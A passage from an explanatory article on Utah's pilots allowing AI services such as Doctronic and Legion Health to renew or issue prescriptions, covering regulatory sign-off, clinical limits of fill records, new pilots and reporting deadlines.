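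Public Citizen, a consumer group, argues in Worst Pills, Best Pills' *Artificial Intelligence and Drug Prescribing* (2026) that medical boards, not commerce departments, should approve systems like Utah's. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can't approve a pilot alone, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, because the agency that regulates the profession has to sign too. But in this case that agency was the licensing division, and the doctors who advise it found out after it had signed.

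### The pilots that followed

By the time Mello raised the worry about expansion, Utah had also allowed a second company, Legion Health, to renew some psychiatric drugs, and Doctronic was in talks with Arizona and Wyoming. Psychiatric renewals depend heavily on how the patient seems, which a fill record never includes. Someone whose antidepressant has set off a manic episode, for example, may report feeling better than ever.

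By October, two more companies, Nolla Health and August AI, and two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, had joined the programme (Bruce, 2026, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*). Health systems hold the test results and notes that Doctronic lacks, so an AI working inside one could in principle make much better renewal decisions. The new pilots include acne treatment and physical therapy after childbirth, and the state has brought in outside evaluators (Stevens, 2026, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*).

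The acne pilot goes beyond renewals by letting an AI issue a patient's first prescription, although a doctor must still review every case, according to KLIF's *Can AI Prescribe Medicine?* (2026). No earlier clinician has examined these patients or chosen the drug, so the AI and the reviewing doctor have more to get right. The outside evaluators could start by testing the AI on the simulated patient whose acne came from polycystic ovary syndrome, which no online service recognised in 2016.

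Doctronic's original 12 months ended in late October 2026. The agreement allows one extension of up to 12 months, and Nonalgorithmic still described the service as open to patients on 19 November, which suggests that the state granted one. Doctronic must submit its final report, including any harms, lawsuits and complaints, within 30 days of the agreement's end. With a full extension, that report would not be due until November 2027.
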